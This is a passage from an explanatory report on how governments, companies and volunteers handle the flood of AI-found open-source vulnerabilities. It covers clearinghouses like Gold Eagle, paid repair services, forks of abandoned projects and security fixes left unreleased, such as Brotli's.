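The US government has set up a similar clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. Jamison (2026) reports in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that on 2 June the president ordered the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA to coordinate scanning for vulnerabilities, check the results and set priorities for repairs. The White House launched the programme on 14 July and promised to receive and patch flaws at unprecedented speed and scale.

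SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the government would coordinate repairs rather than order companies to make them. The government had not yet said which agency would run the programme day to day or how it would protect the data. The Defense Department also takes part, and some maintainers may hesitate to share unfixed flaws with it because governments also use such flaws for spying.

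The software CISA introduced in August does a narrower job. It takes in reports, helps check them and removes duplicates. If a report qualifies for coordinated disclosure, the software opens a case in CISA's version of VINCE. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agency began moving to a new system, VINCE-NT, in September.

Removing duplicate reports saves a maintainer less time than adding a test and a good patch to the remaining reports. Suppose a maintainer receives ten bare reports, three of which repeat flaws described in the other seven. At the rates in the earlier backlog example, the three duplicates take nine hours to triage, and the other seven reports, which are mostly right, take 52.5 hours. A clearinghouse that catches the duplicates saves the maintainer 15% of the work. If someone also adds a test and a good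 patch to each of the remaining seven, they take 19.6 hours, which saves another 53% of the original total.

In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) noted at the launch that analysts also asked whether it could get flaws fixed. No public figures on repairs seem to exist yet.

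Having too many clearinghouses is also a risk. Companies and foundations announced at least five programmes for securing open source within about two months in 2026, and Gold Eagle is in addition to these. If a bank reports a flaw to Akrites and a researcher reports it to CISA, the maintainer may get it twice unless Akrites and CISA compare their lists. Akrites says it will coordinate with governments, and systems based on the same software should make this easier.

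### Repairs for paying customers

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Project Lightwell in May, backed by $5 billion, 400 times the $12.5 million that AI and cloud companies gave to open-source security in March. It isn't clear how much of the $5 billion will pay for repairs. Máirín Duffy, an engineer at Red Hat, told Poireault that Lightwell's mission is to serve Red Hat's enterprise customers who use at-risk package versions.

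Chainguard announced Athena in June with the banks JPMorgan Chase and BNY. Chainguard's head of security, Quincy Castro, said banks had contacted the company because advanced AI models had found vulnerabilities that the banks weren't equipped to fix. Few organisations have more money or security staff than a large bank. If even banks can't fix the vulnerabilities they find in other people's code, giving a volunteer the same model won't be enough.

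Whether such services widen the security gap depends on where the fixes go. A company can send a fix to the original project or ship it only in its own packages. If it ships the fix only in its own packages, its customers get a well-funded copy of the software while the original stays unfixed. The table shows invented exposure figures for a library where 20% of users are customers of the company.

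| What happens | Customers | Other users | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fixes the flaws | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The company fixes only its own packages | 20 | 100 | 80 | 84 |
| The same, and attackers study the fixes | 20 | 130 | 110 | 108 |
| The company also sends the fixes upstream | 20 | 50 | 30 | 44 |

A fix that a company ships only to its customers can leave users worse off on average, because attackers can study the fix while other users have none to install. If the company also sends its fixes upstream, everyone is safer than before, though the gap between customers and other users still widens because customers tend to get updates sooner.

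Companies have reasons to send fixes upstream, including less work later and the EU's coming rules for manufacturers. The chief executive of RapidFort, another security company in Akrites, warned at the launch against fragmenting open source "behind proprietary walls".

But a company that sells repaired packages also profits when the free version is less safe. And many customers run old versions that the original project no longer supports, so the maintainer may have nowhere to put the fix. There is a plausible risk that Lightwell's and Athena's repairs mainly protect customers, but there seem to be no public figures on how many reach the original projects.

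### Forks and abandoned projects

Open-source licences allow anyone to fork a project, which means copying its code and developing the copy independently. In *The hardest fork*, Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, guesses that coordinated disclosure can work for at most half of all projects, even with a lot of effort. In the rest, the maintainer is gone, doesn't want to help or can't finish in time. Lorenc wants one trusted, neutral organisation to maintain forks of these projects.

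Lorenc expects that, without such an organisation, cloud providers and security companies will make their own forks of the same libraries, each with different fixes. Users would then struggle to find out which flaws remain in which copy. Chainguard sells maintained packages and would benefit if more companies saw forks as the answer. Lorenc also admits that he has no idea whether the plan will work.

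The work seems feasible for a limited number of projects. Spending an hour a week on each of 1,000 abandoned libraries would take 52,000 hours a year, or about 32 full-time engineers. An hour a week would be enough for a quiet library, but not for one that has just received 45 candidate vulnerabilities from an AI scan.

Getting the fork to users is harder. If nghttp2 lost its maintainers, Debian could package a fork, and the web shop from the earlier example would receive it with its normal updates. But a program that downloads a library by name from PyPI or npm would keep getting the original unless the program's developers switched to the fork's name or the package collection gave the original name to the new team. Transferring names too readily would make it easier for an attacker like Jia Tan to take over a library.

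Mbed TLS could be an early test. Unlike the maintainers of most abandoned projects, its maintainers have given months of notice. They stop work in April 2027, which leaves time to find successors or arrange a fork.

### Fixes that never reach a release

Only 14 of the 55 fixes in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot had reached a release by mid-November. In Patch the Planet, maintainers had merged fixes for 23% of the issues. If the same share of those fixes had been released, users would have fixes for about 6% of the issues.

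A flaw can become widely known while its finished fix is still waiting for a release, as happened with Brotli, Google's open-source compression library. A developer added a fix for a serious memory flaw to Brotli's public code on 27 February 2026, but Google published neither a release nor an advisory. The flaw became widely known on 21 October, 236 days later, according to Zorz (2026) in *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)*. Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on servers, contains a copy of Brotli, and its maintainers warned that attackers might be able to run their own code on those servers.

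Corrected versions of Brotli came out at about the same time. Within a week, exploits were public and a security company had recorded attempts to use one. Microsoft's .NET, the video software FFmpeg and many other programs also include the library, but they are vulnerable only if they decompress data that an attacker controls.

Anyone who read Brotli's code during those eight months could have found the fix and worked backwards to the flaw. Google has plenty of money and security staff, so a lack of money doesn't always explain a missing release. The developers may not have realised in February how dangerous the flaw was.

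Maintainers often do know. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviewed Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security who looks for fixes that are in a project's main code but not in its latest release. Nisimi calls these "backport gaps" because someone should have backported the fix (copied it into the released version). In most cases, the change mentioned a security advisory by number. That made the gaps easy for Nisimi to find, and attackers can run the same search.

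Backporting is mostly manual work, and only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Nisimi thinks small teams neglect it because they concentrate on new features. Some projects have a label that should start backporting automatically, but nobody remembers to use it, or the automation doesn't work. By Nisimi's own count, the search has produced thousands of results, many in popular projects, but it isn't clear how many of the gaps an attacker could exploit.

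Getting an existing fix released may be the easiest way for outsiders to start helping small projects, because somebody has already found the flaw, written the patch and reviewed it. A simple script can compare the main code with the latest release, with no need for a restricted model, and a volunteer can prepare the missing update for the maintainer to publish. Adapting a patch to old versions takes more work, as it did for curl's October fixes, because the surrounding code may have changed.

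Some old versions never get a fix from their maintainers. The Node.js maintainers fixed three release lines after the Brotli disclosure but left out versions 20, 23 and 25, which they no longer support. Anyone still running those versions has to upgrade, pay a company for a patched copy, or write the patch themselves.
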